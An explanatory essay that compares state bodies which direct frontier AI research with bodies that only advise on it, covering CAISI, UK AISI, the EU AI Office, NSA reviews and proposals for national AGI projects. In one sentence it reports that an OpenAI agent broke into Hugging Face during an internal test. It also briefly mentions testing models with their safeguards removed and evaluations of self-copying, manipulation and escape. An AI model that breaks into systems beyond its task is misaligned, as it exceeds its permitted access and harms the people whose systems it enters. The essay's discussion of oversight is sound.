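# Should a State Body Overseeing Frontier AI Research Direct It or Advise on It?

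## Directing research, advising on it, and the powers in between

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, together with the research that produces them. The same general-purpose model may write software, answer questions about chemistry and search a company's network for weak points. Researchers train a model on large amounts of data, using thousands of specialised chips, then test it and adjust its behaviour, and finally release it to customers. A company may use a model internally for some time before anyone outside sees it. A state that wants to oversee the research can step in at any of these points.

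Private companies do nearly all frontier AI research. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of a yearly survey of the field, industry produced more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025. The United States accounted for 59 notable models that year and China for 35. The leading companies, known as labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They no longer disclose the model size, amount of training data or training time for several of the largest systems.

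That secrecy is one reason a government might want its own body to watch the research, and the possible harms are another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists people losing control of AI systems, malicious use (to make biological weapons, for instance), war between great powers, and an authoritarian regime that nobody can dislodge. Barnett and Scher work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that favours an eventual halt to frontier development, and they rate these dangers higher than many in the field do. But even a government that doesn't share their forecast faces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), on which more than 100 independent experts advised, calls an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that do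 not work, and waiting may leave the public exposed. A state body with its own testers can at least shorten the wait for evidence.

A directive body decides which research gets done, by command, contract or ownership. An advisory body tests, reports and recommends, but cannot compel anyone to follow its advice. The same body can direct some research and only advise on the rest. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs its own studies and has more than £15 million to give in grants, so it directs the research it runs or funds. It has no say over what OpenAI or Google DeepMind work on next, so its role towards those labs is advisory.

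### The ladder of powers

Several powers lie between pure advice and full direction. The table lists them roughly in order of how much of the decision passes from the lab to the state.

| Rung | Power | What the body needs | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comment on request | A few experts, and whatever information the person asking hands over | A council asks a local history society about plans for an old building |
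| 2 | Test and publish, with access to models | Skilled testers, equipment, and access by agreement or by law | A government agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the results |
| 3 | Advise someone who has a duty to respond | A law that says who must answer, and by when | An English coroner warns a hospital of a danger to patients, and the hospital must reply within 56 days |
| 4 | Attach conditions to public money | A budget that the recipient wants a share of, and staff to check compliance | The US government withholds some road money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol |
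| 5 | License, delay or forbid | A statute, inspectors, a right to information, and penalties | A food inspector closes a dirty kitchen |
| 6 | Choose projects and pay for them by contract | A large budget, and staff who know the field well enough to choose | A city hires a builder to put a bridge where the city wants one |
| 7 | Own the laboratory | Capital, buildings, computers, and researchers on the public payroll | A town runs its own waterworks |

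The weaker powers depend mostly on information. To test a model properly, a body needs access to it, often to a version without its usual safeguards. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing unit, gets such versions by agreement with the labs, and announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Testing also costs more than commenting. UK AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, while CAISI has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

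One agency can hold two of these powers at once. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how the American road-safety agency shares its crash data with the public and then prescribes national standards for vehicles. CAISI and UK AISI can run the AI equivalent of a crash test, but neither can set a binding standard afterwards.

A duty to respond legally requires a decision-maker to answer advice, usually in public, but not to follow it. The duty is easy to administer, and it makes advice harder to refuse, because the minister or company has to give reasons that other people can attack. CAISI's advice carries no such duty. Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or at the labs is legally obliged to listen to it. The same gap could weaken the board proposed in the ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to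 Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board would find the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and suggest how to prevent more of them. It could not regulate anyone, so its influence would depend in large part on whether anyone had to answer its suggestions.

Conditions on public money influence only those who want the money. Labs are funded mainly by private capital, and public money matters to them chiefly as government purchases. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A federal judge later called the move "Orwellian". The threat to its government sales did not stop Anthropic from developing new models.

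Licensing needs a statute and people to apply it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff days before the European Union's powers over those models took effect in August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

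Recommendations can work as licence conditions if a lab must follow them before releasing a model. The American AI Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in November 2026, would create this kind of arrangement. Labs would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, and would then issue recommendations. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a lab would generally have to carry these out before release, although it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

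To choose projects, a body needs staff who can tell a promising line of research from a poor one, a different skill from inspecting a finished product. American wartime research agencies did this on a vast scale in the 1940s. In AI, the examples so far are small. CAISI and Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, developed 600 chemistry questions to measure how much models help people with work that could also be used for harm. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the government picked chemistry as the subject (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Barnett and Scher describe the most extreme form of direction, a US National Project, in which the American government races to develop advanced AI itself and to gain control over its development worldwide.

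### Steering and stopping

A state can have authority to stop research without authority to steer it, or the reverse. Stopping power is legal authority to forbid, delay or license research or releases, without authority to choose what researchers do instead. A food inspector, for example, can close a kitchen but cannot choose its menu. A higher rung on the ladder therefore does not always include the powers of the rungs below it. A government that owned a laboratory (rung 7) might still have no way to halt a private one (rung 5).

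The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, is a fairly pure case of stopping power. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order the company to slow a system down or shut it off, but it would gain no say over what the company built next. Defying an emergency order would bring fines of $20 million a day.

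Barnett and Scher make the same distinction on a global scale. They contrast the National Project with an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI work if governments decide to. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low with an Off Switch and a halt, and high with a National Project. These ratings are the judgements of two advocates of a halt, who concede that halting is hard to carry out and is not a complete strategy. The distinction doesn't depend on the ratings, because someone can want the state to be able to halt frontier AI work and still think it would direct that work badly.

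Some powers that stop short of directing research can still change what researchers work on. If the NSA could hold back a model until its maker added a particular safeguard, the maker's researchers would have to spend time building it. A ban on one line of work also moves people and chips into others, even though no official has chosen which ones.

It also matters whether a power applies to research or only to releases. The Kill Switch Act covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents that happen outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have covered that breach, which began inside an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

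### Today's bodies, on paper and in practice

Four bodies recur in the debate.

- CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, tests frontier models by voluntary agreement with the labs (rung 2). It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and its official initials since autumn 2026 are CAISSI.
- UK AISI, a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models before and after release and informs policymakers (rung 2).
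- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand information, fine companies, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market (rung 5).
- The NSA, the American code-breaking and code-making agency, leads a classified programme for measuring what models can do in cyber operations (rung 2, without the publishing).

The NSA's role is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. In it, he asked labs to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order does not require labs to obtain a license. Labs may also decline to take part.

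A body's formal power is what the law lets it do, and its influence is how far others act on its wishes. It may have much more of one than the other. The NSA now seems to have far more influence than its place on the ladder implies. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He doesn't name the models or the legal authority, so it is hard to tell how much of the labs' compliance was voluntary.

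The EU AI Office is closer to the opposite case. Its legal powers are the strongest of the four, but it still prefers to discuss informally with companies how they meet the rules. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the formal powers as a fallback for when discussion fails. The Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

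CAISI and UK AISI have similar powers, but UK AISI has much more influence. In the safety documents for their 2026 models GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none, according to Transformer. UK AISI has nearly six times CAISI's funding, and its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser. CAISI has no permanent legal basis, though a House committee voted in June 2026 to advance a bill that would give it one, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable for a time in 2026. CAISI appears to have tested one of the models days earlier, but according to Transformer, the results had little influence on the decision, which the president's advisers and several business leaders fought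 over.

### Capture, dual mandates and secrets

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body's decisions come to favour the industry it oversees. It can happen without bribery, because a body that depends on companies for access, information and future jobs for its staff has reasons to stay on good terms with them. ABC News reports that some critics already fear officials will alter or mute CAISI's findings in deference to the tech industry.

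A body has a dual mandate when it must both promote a technology and police it. The EU AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models and also promotes the use of AI across Europe, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. CAISI has a milder form of the problem because it sits in a department whose main mission is economic growth, and some members of Congress have discussed moving it for that reason.

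Classified information is material that a government restricts to people with a security clearance. Some tests need it, because judging whether a model could help to build a weapon or break into a military network may require knowledge that the state keeps secret. Outsiders therefore cannot check these tests or dispute the results. Governments can also withhold the rules for testing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not released it in September.

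## The case for a state body that directs research

J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and communist, made the classic case for planned research in his 1939 book *The Social Function of Science*, which he had sketched a year earlier in an essay of the same title (Bernal 1938). The essay began with hunger, disease and war. People had once accepted these as part of nature, but Bernal argued that science could now end most of them and that they survived because of outdated political and economic systems. Serious, well-funded research might find the causes of the evils that still looked incurable, and he called the failure to fund it "but one step removed from the starving of man". He thought capitalism had helped science to grow but would never let it serve everyone, so society had to take conscious control.

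The book turned this into a programme, which Rose and Rose describe in *Red Scientist* (1999). Bernal estimated in 1936 that Britain spent about 0.1% of its gross national product on science, against 0.6% in the United States, and he called for 1%. He wanted a plan for the country's research and another for each laboratory. A council of scientific staff, including technicians, would run each laboratory in place of an autocratic director.

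Opponents took this to mean that officials would dictate laboratory methods. The biologist J. R. Baker joked that Bernal would soon make him stain his samples with methylene blue instead of gentian violet. Bernal replied that planning should create the conditions in which scientists could think freely. According to Times Higher Education's *Selling science short*, his circle accepted that nobody could run science like a branch of the civil service, and wanted planners who knew science well. On the ladder of powers, then, Bernal's planners would have set budgets and priorities (rungs 6 and 7) and left methods to the researchers. His model country did not show this restraint. As Pielke notes in *In Retrospect* (2014), Bernal thought the Soviet Union was putting science to its proper use, but the Soviet state went on to impose a false theory of heredity on its biologists.

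### Proposals for a state AI project

Most people who want the American government to run frontier AI research argue from national security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, to follow soon after. His main claim, which he calls descriptive, is that officials will step in once they grasp what the labs are building, whether or not anyone wants them to. But he also thinks they should, because he doesn't trust a start-up with a technology that could decide wars.

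His project would not have to put researchers on the public payroll. He compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their work in a joint venture with the government and the big cloud-computing companies. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could develop civilian uses on their own.

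Also in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The new programme's purpose would be "racing to and acquiring" AGI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) lists this among many signs that nuclear comparisons have taken over the AI debate. Another is that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

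Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies contributed different amounts of money and got different levels of access in return, though he admits the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. He ranked three kinds of project on seven qualities.

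| Kind of project | Ranked first for | Ranked second for | Ranked last for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by the United States with its allies | Legitimacy, safety, not provoking a race, peacefulness, resistance to misuse | Security | Feasibility |
| Run by one government | Security | Legitimacy, safety, feasibility | Not provoking a race, peacefulness, resistance to misuse |
| Run by private companies | Feasibility | Not provoking a race, peacefulness, resistance to misuse | Legitimacy, security, safety |

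In Belfield's judgement, a national project beats the private labs on legitimacy, security and safety, but comes last on keeping the peace, resisting misuse and not provoking rivals. That is awkward for anyone who wants a purely American project, though these are one researcher's judgements, and Belfield says the field has no consensus on the matter.

In 2026 the idea of public ownership spread well beyond security circles. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government should own half of each large AI company, and Trump administration officials reportedly held early talks with labs about taking shares or a cut of profits. Adam Thierer discusses and opposes both ideas in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright government ownership, from a "soft" kind that works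 through stakes and profit-sharing. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for the hard kind, without compensation, and treats control of AI as a question of whether the public or a few owners are sovereign. Futurism reported that even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path.

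A state that owned a stake in an AI company would direct the company's research only if it used its votes to choose projects. A government could own half of OpenAI and collect its dividends without ever asking what the researchers were doing.

### Ending the race between labs

Safety work takes time, and a lab that stops to do it may fall behind one that carries on. Labs might therefore keep racing even if they would all prefer a slower pace. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse found an example in Anthropic's safety policy, which in 2025 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no side on whether the United States should merge its AI research into one project, but she names relief from this competitive pressure as a clear advantage of doing so. One project could set a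 single list of danger signs that would halt work, without worrying that a competitor would ignore them. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that the United States may want to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, and that separate companies would find it hard to agree on when to do that.

For this to work, the project has to be the only one. A government laboratory that opened alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would be a fourth competitor. The government would have to buy the others out, persuade them to merge, or deprive them of computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how it might use the Defense Production Act to cut off their computing power. The act lets the government compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and gives the president some control over how scarce materials and facilities are allocated. If the project claimed enough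 of the country's AI chips, nobody else could train a frontier model, even though the labs would stay in private hands. Lawyers disagree about whether a president could go this far, especially without Congress or the courts.

One objection is that other governments would speed up. A rival that saw the United States pool its best researchers and chips might fear for its own security, and Belfield expects it to respond by racing or by threatening conflict. Racing governments have the same reason to cut corners as racing companies. The Commission's proposal invites this response because it makes winning a race the programme's purpose. Aschenbrenner accepts that there will be a race with China and wants a lead large enough to leave time for caution. That lead would have to last for some time, and he thinks spies could wipe it out.

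The objection is strongest against a national project. Belfield thinks an alliance could show its peaceful intentions more convincingly. But he rules out China as a member, so the Chinese government might not see much difference between an American project and an American-led one. Secrecy would add to the problem, because a government that can't see a project's limits may plan for the worst. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a partial remedy, in which a separate team, perhaps at an Energy Department laboratory, would develop ways to check whether countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI. The team could work with foreign researchers because it wouldn't need access to the project's models. Rivals would have less reason to race if such checks worked, but they couldn't check a project that hid everything, including its limits.

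### Keeping the models from thieves

A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. If China stole the weights of the best American system, the American lead would disappear immediately. The benefit of any caution by American researchers would also disappear, because China could run the model as carelessly as it liked. Aschenbrenner considers the risk of theft enough on its own to justify a government project.

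There is some evidence that the labs are vulnerable. The strongest claim comes from *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report on how to set up and secure a national project, which describes every American frontier lab as almost certainly penetrated by China. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND, a policy research institute. In 2024 no company had reached level three, at which it could probably keep out organised cybercriminals. Stopping a determined state takes level four or five. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop the best-resourced thieves without government help.

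A government could, however, vet a lab's staff, share intelligence about hackers and guard its data centres without choosing its experiments. Belfield himself suggests, in his proposals for ordinary regulation, that labs may come to need advice and support from the intelligence services. Aschenbrenner would answer that advice won't be enough. He expects researchers to work in sealed rooms under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave their jobs, and he thinks a company under such rules would effectively be a defence project. He may be right about daily life there, but the government could impose all those rules and still let the company decide what to research, so the security argument supports state protection more firmly than state direction.

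The best answer to the worry about rival states is an allied project, which might frighten China less than a national one. But every ally adds people and buildings from which secrets could leak, so Belfield ranks a national project above an allied one on security. Supporters of direction have to decide whether they fear leaks or China's reaction more.

### Public aims and public power

Bernal's oldest argument, that the public should have a say in the aims of research that will alter everyone's life, applies to AI with little change. Belfield doubts that private companies can legitimately make decisions on this scale, partly because nothing guarantees that they would share the benefits. He thinks advanced AI might change society so deeply that it would need democratic consent. Sanders and Ackerman reach a similar conclusion from the left.

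Aschenbrenner argues that private chief executives shouldn't command superintelligence. Democracies don't let them control nuclear weapons, and he expects superintelligence to be at least as powerful. Laws, courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the labs' own governance arrangements, he says, failed the first time anyone tested them. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, and he returned within days.

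Thierer argues that the state can pursue public aims through broad-based taxes and general regulations, without owning anything. This answers the argument about money well, because a tax on AI profits could pay for schools no matter who chose the research. Thierer's point does less to settle who should command a model with military power.

Government command can also put too much power in one place, which is the greater difficulty. Gibbons points out that an American president can order a nuclear strike alone. Some members of Congress want to limit this authority, and polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with it. She thinks the nuclear comparison is a useful warning about the power of single individuals, including heads of labs who can decide to release a model that may harm millions. The warning applies equally to a president in charge of a national AI project. Moving the final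 decision from Altman to the president would still leave it with one person, though voters can remove a president.

In other ways the comparison misleads. A nuclear weapon does its damage when a leader orders its use. The harms that Gibbons describes mostly occur after a company releases a model to the public, which has no nuclear equivalent, and people use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A secret laboratory could keep its own models from the public, but it would not affect models that people were already using. Gibbons also wants the US government to have more time to deal with these threats. A crash programme like the Manhattan Project would leave it less time, because such programmes are meant to speed up development.

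How much power a project concentrates depends on its design. Belfield describes chips that would start a training run only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures, which would give each party a veto. If allied governments had to sign, no president could use the project alone. But the chips would take years to develop. Making the project public would also help, because Congress and the press could watch it, but one government would still be in charge. Aschenbrenner wants the Senate to confirm the project's key officials, and notes that even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project.

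### A board that could say no

Hastings-Woodhouse gives the fullest account of how a government project might govern itself. In her account, a board of civilians with technical expertise would make the most important decisions. She suggests recruiting from CAISI, from independent safety organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and from people who test defence technology. A long record of AI publications would not be enough to qualify someone. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most hadn't heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who knew more of these ideas saw the risks differently.

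Congress would give the board two main legal powers. The board would approve or refuse the training of any model that used more computing power than an agreed threshold, and it would decide whether researchers could use a new model inside the project, for example to speed up AI research. A large model would face checkpoints before and after its main training, before internal use, and before it received access to new systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed, though a simple majority would be enough for decisions that were easy to reverse.

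Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's. She still wants the project to require one, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run at once, much as a Toyota worker can stop a production line. That person would have to justify the halt to the project's safety teams, perhaps within an hour, and more senior people would have to approve a longer pause. The board would make the final decision. The president could also order an immediate halt. A separate audit team would check whether researchers followed the rules, and another team would estimate the danger at each checkpoint.

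The board has two main models, both from the nuclear industry. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has up to five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. No more than three may belong to the same party, and by law all must be respected experts in nuclear safety. The Energy Department must give the Safety Board access to its weapons facilities and answer its recommendations, but may reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has five members and nearly 3,000 staff, can make binding rules for civilian reactors. Hastings-Woodhouse considers it the closer match. She rejects as a model the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee, which only advised the president. Four physicists advised the committee but were not full members.

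Hastings-Woodhouse's board could refuse a training run, but it could not choose a different one or otherwise steer the research, and she would keep it out of decisions about how to use AI against other countries. The president and the project's leaders would still set the project's goals, and they would have a strong reason to resist the board if they believed that China was close behind. She concedes that worries about competition could also affect how much risk the board accepts, even without its members noticing. An allied project might reduce this pressure by appointing board members of several nationalities, though a shared fear of China could influence all of them.

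### Moving effort from capability to safety

If tests of a new model give worrying but unclear results, the best course may be to postpone the next training run for, say, three months and put the spare researchers and chips to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to behave as its makers intend. Aschenbrenner imagines officials facing this choice just as they receive intelligence that China has stolen the model. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow, since the situation might change every week, and he compares the task to fighting a war. A government with a single chain of command could move people and chips on the day it decided to. He admits he isn't confident that a government would do this competently, but he prefers it to leaving start-ups to cope.

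A chief executive can give the same order inside one lab, but the pause is worth having because it applies to all the labs at once, and only a state or a very firm agreement between companies can achieve that. A regulator could ban further training runs everywhere, but it could not tell the idle researchers to work on alignment. Of the four arguments, this one gives the clearest reason for a state body to have the power to direct research as well as halt it.

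Having one organisation run all frontier research also has the clearest drawback, because a wrong idea among its leaders can spread to all of the work. Thierer describes markets as a process of discovery in which competing firms find out what works. He argues that under government ownership, officials would have to pick the firms and the technical solutions in advance, and progress would stagnate.

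The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made a deeper version of this objection to Bernal in the 1940s. Fehér's *Science and Liberalism* explains it with Polanyi's image of a giant jigsaw puzzle. If a manager divides the pieces equally among helpers who work alone, few pieces will fit, but helpers who work at the same table and watch each other will coordinate themselves. Polanyi believed that science advances by steps nobody can predict, and that a committee can therefore plan only routine work. He wrote that the state could "kill or mutilate" the advance of science but could not shape it.

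Fehér finds gaps in Polanyi's argument. The jigsaw shows at most that science can do without a director, not that a director would do harm. Polanyi also limited his claim to pure science, the search for truth for its own sake, and accepted that outsiders could set the goals of applied science. Frontier AI research includes both. Building a larger data centre or a safer customer-service model has a practical goal that an official could set. Working out why a model deceives its testers may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet. Alignment research involves a good deal of work like this, so directing it may be less effective than supporters of direction assume.

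Private labs don't match Polanyi's picture very well either. They compete, but they keep many of their methods secret, so their researchers can't fully see and build on one another's work. Bringing these researchers into a single state project would let them see those methods for the first time. If the project were secret, though, academics and researchers abroad would see even less than they do now.

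Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project give each approach to alignment its own team, because nobody knows which will succeed. The teams would compare results regularly and could merge if one approach looked especially promising. This would preserve some variety, which answers part of Thierer's objection. The rest of the objection applies to any single project, whether open or secret, national or allied. An outsider with an unpopular idea can now try another lab or found one. In a single project, the same managers would decide which teams to start and close, and a researcher they turned down would have nowhere else to build a frontier model.

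## The case for a state body that only advises

The case for limiting the state to advice begins with the claim that nobody at the centre can know enough to steer research well. Polanyi (1962) explained this in *The Republic of Science* by comparing scientists with people shelling peas. A group would shell as many peas if each person worked in a separate room, but science would soon stop if scientists were separated in this way, because they choose their next problem in the light of what others have just found. Polanyi called this coordination by mutual adjustment and illustrated it with a group assembling a jigsaw puzzle. If a manager took charge of the puzzle, the whole group would be only as effective as one person.

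Polanyi thought a cleverer manager would not help much, because no scientist understands more than a tiny part of science. A chemist can judge other chemists and the physicists whose work borders on chemistry. Those physicists can judge colleagues further away. Common standards spread along these chains, so what Polanyi calls scientific opinion exists only in fragments, among thousands of people who accept one another's judgements at second hand. He did not object to public funding as long as scientific opinion decided where the money went.

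Polanyi also thought that nobody could predict the uses of research. In January 1945, neither he nor the philosopher Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity when asked about its uses on a BBC programme. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later, and Polanyi pointed out that Einstein could not have aimed at such a result forty years earlier. He was surely right about Einstein, but the American government was already building the bomb in secret at the time of the broadcast. Planners could organise the work that turned later physics into a weapon, even though none could have commissioned relativity itself.

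Polanyi's other main example comes from 1945 and 1946. The University Grants Committee, which distributed state money to British universities, asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list important subjects that universities were neglecting. Polanyi helped write the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial. Sir Charles Darwin, the physicist who had proposed the exercise, called the results "rather disappointing", and the universities seem to have taken almost no notice. Polanyi thought this proved that a central authority cannot improve on scientists' own choices, but the Royal Society was only giving advice. If its fellows could not give useful advice on which subjects needed more work, a body that advises labs on what to research next will struggle too. A body that tests a finished model has an easier task, because it needs to know only what that model can do.

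Polanyi left research in industrial and government laboratories out of his argument, and most frontier AI research happens in industrial ones. A chief executive who assigns a thousand researchers to one product is also a central authority. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but favors more moderate versions of his main conclusions. Polanyi also accepted that a state could stop research, as the Soviet government had stopped genetics for twenty-five years. His theory gives a reason not to steer research, but anyone who wants the state to advise and never forbid needs further reasons.

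### The Haldane principle

Britain's Haldane principle resembles Polanyi's theory turned into policy. Under the principle, as most people understand it, researchers rather than politicians decide how to spend public research money. It is named after Richard Haldane, a lawyer and politician who chaired an inquiry into the organisation of government that reported in 1918.

The Haldane principle is not in Haldane's report. The historian David Edgerton, in *The ‘Haldane Principle’ and other invented traditions in science policy*, searched parliamentary records, the journal *Nature* and an archive of academic articles, and concluded that the principle did not exist in 1962. Lord Hailsham, a Conservative who had been in charge of the research councils, used the phrase in 1964 to attack a new Labour government for creating a Ministry of Technology. Edgerton thinks Hailsham had learned much from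 a lobby for scientific freedom whose leading members included Polanyi and the biologist J. R. Baker. The principle may therefore owe more to Polanyi than to Haldane.

Haldane himself wanted an independent ministry to oversee general research, Edgerton said in a talk reported by Times Higher Education. He also wanted research councils to work alongside the government departments that did their own research, each under a different kind of control, according to LSE's *Lessons from the past* (2019). The government did not state the modern principle in full until December 2010, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology (2015).

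Parliament then put the Haldane principle into law in the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*. The Act's version covers only individual research proposals, which should be assessed for quality and likely impact, for example by peer review, before a funding decision. Ministers must "have regard" to the principle when they give money to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funding agency, or tell it how to spend that money. UKRI must obey their instructions. Ministers must publish the size of each grant, but these sections of the Act don't require them to explain why they set the principle aside, so the protection is weaker than a duty to respond.

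The Haldane principle offers a division of labour that a government could copy, in which ministers choose the budget and the broad subjects, and people who know the field judge each project. The principle concerns public money, so it has no legal bearing on how OpenAI or Anthropic spends its investors' money. Even in Britain it never covered most research. Edgerton notes that the wartime work on radar and the atomic bomb took place outside the research councils.

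### Practical reasons to stop at advice

An advisory body can change its approach more easily than a regulator can. If its testers find that they have been measuring the wrong thing, they can run a different test next month. A regulator may need a new rule or even a new law, and companies will already have spent money complying with the old one. The British government changed the direction of its advisory body in early 2025, when it turned the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

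Politicians can redirect or silence an advisory body as easily as one that directs research. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge of CAISI, according to Transformer. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

Labs may also share more with a body that cannot punish them. The AI Security Institute has no regulatory powers, and it says its close work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". This gives the argument some support, although outsiders can't tell how much the labs withhold.

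The argument also depends on keeping testers separate from people who can punish labs. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which in 2026 used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, so a lab that gives CAISI a model can't be sure that only the testers will know what they learn.

Advice is also easier to justify while experts disagree about the danger. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, considers what governments should do if AI systems begin to automate AI research. Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, were responding to an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" frontier development. They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, so they look for measures that would have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never arrived.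 They also want to avoid a new regulator that someone could misuse. Giving officials more information and expertise meets both conditions.

Some of their proposals would be mandatory, though. They point out that much of the best information about automated research stays inside the companies. They would keep publication of the science voluntary, but they want Congress to pass laws on risk management, incident reports and whistle-blower protection. One bill they discuss, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and regularly send the Commerce Department confidential reports on the risks of models they use internally.

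A body that received such reports could still be purely advisory, because it would have no power over what the labs did next. It would know more, and a lab could no longer shut it out by refusing to sign an agreement. But labs might become less candid and tell officials only what the law required.

### How a test becomes advice

An advisory body relies on labs agreeing to give it access to their models. CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The original agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release but, as the Congressional Research Service notes, not for public transparency about the tests.

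The lab then supplies the model. Under the 2026 agreements, it may hand over a version with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. A released model will usually refuse to help someone plan a cyberattack, so its answers don't show whether it could. Testers can measure that ability once the refusals are gone. They can also test the normal version to see how hard its safeguards are to bypass.

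Besides help with cyberattacks, UK AISI tests whether models can copy themselves, manipulate people, do AI research on their own and escape human control. It published its testing software, Inspect, in 2024 so that others could use it. Late that year it reported on two tests it had run jointly with its American counterpart, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, before the models were released.

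The testers give their findings to the lab, which decides what to do about them. It may fix a weakness, dispute it or release the model anyway. Some labs mention the findings in the system card, a safety document they publish with the model. The testers may also publish a general report, such as UK AISI's December 2025 report on trends in two years of its tests.

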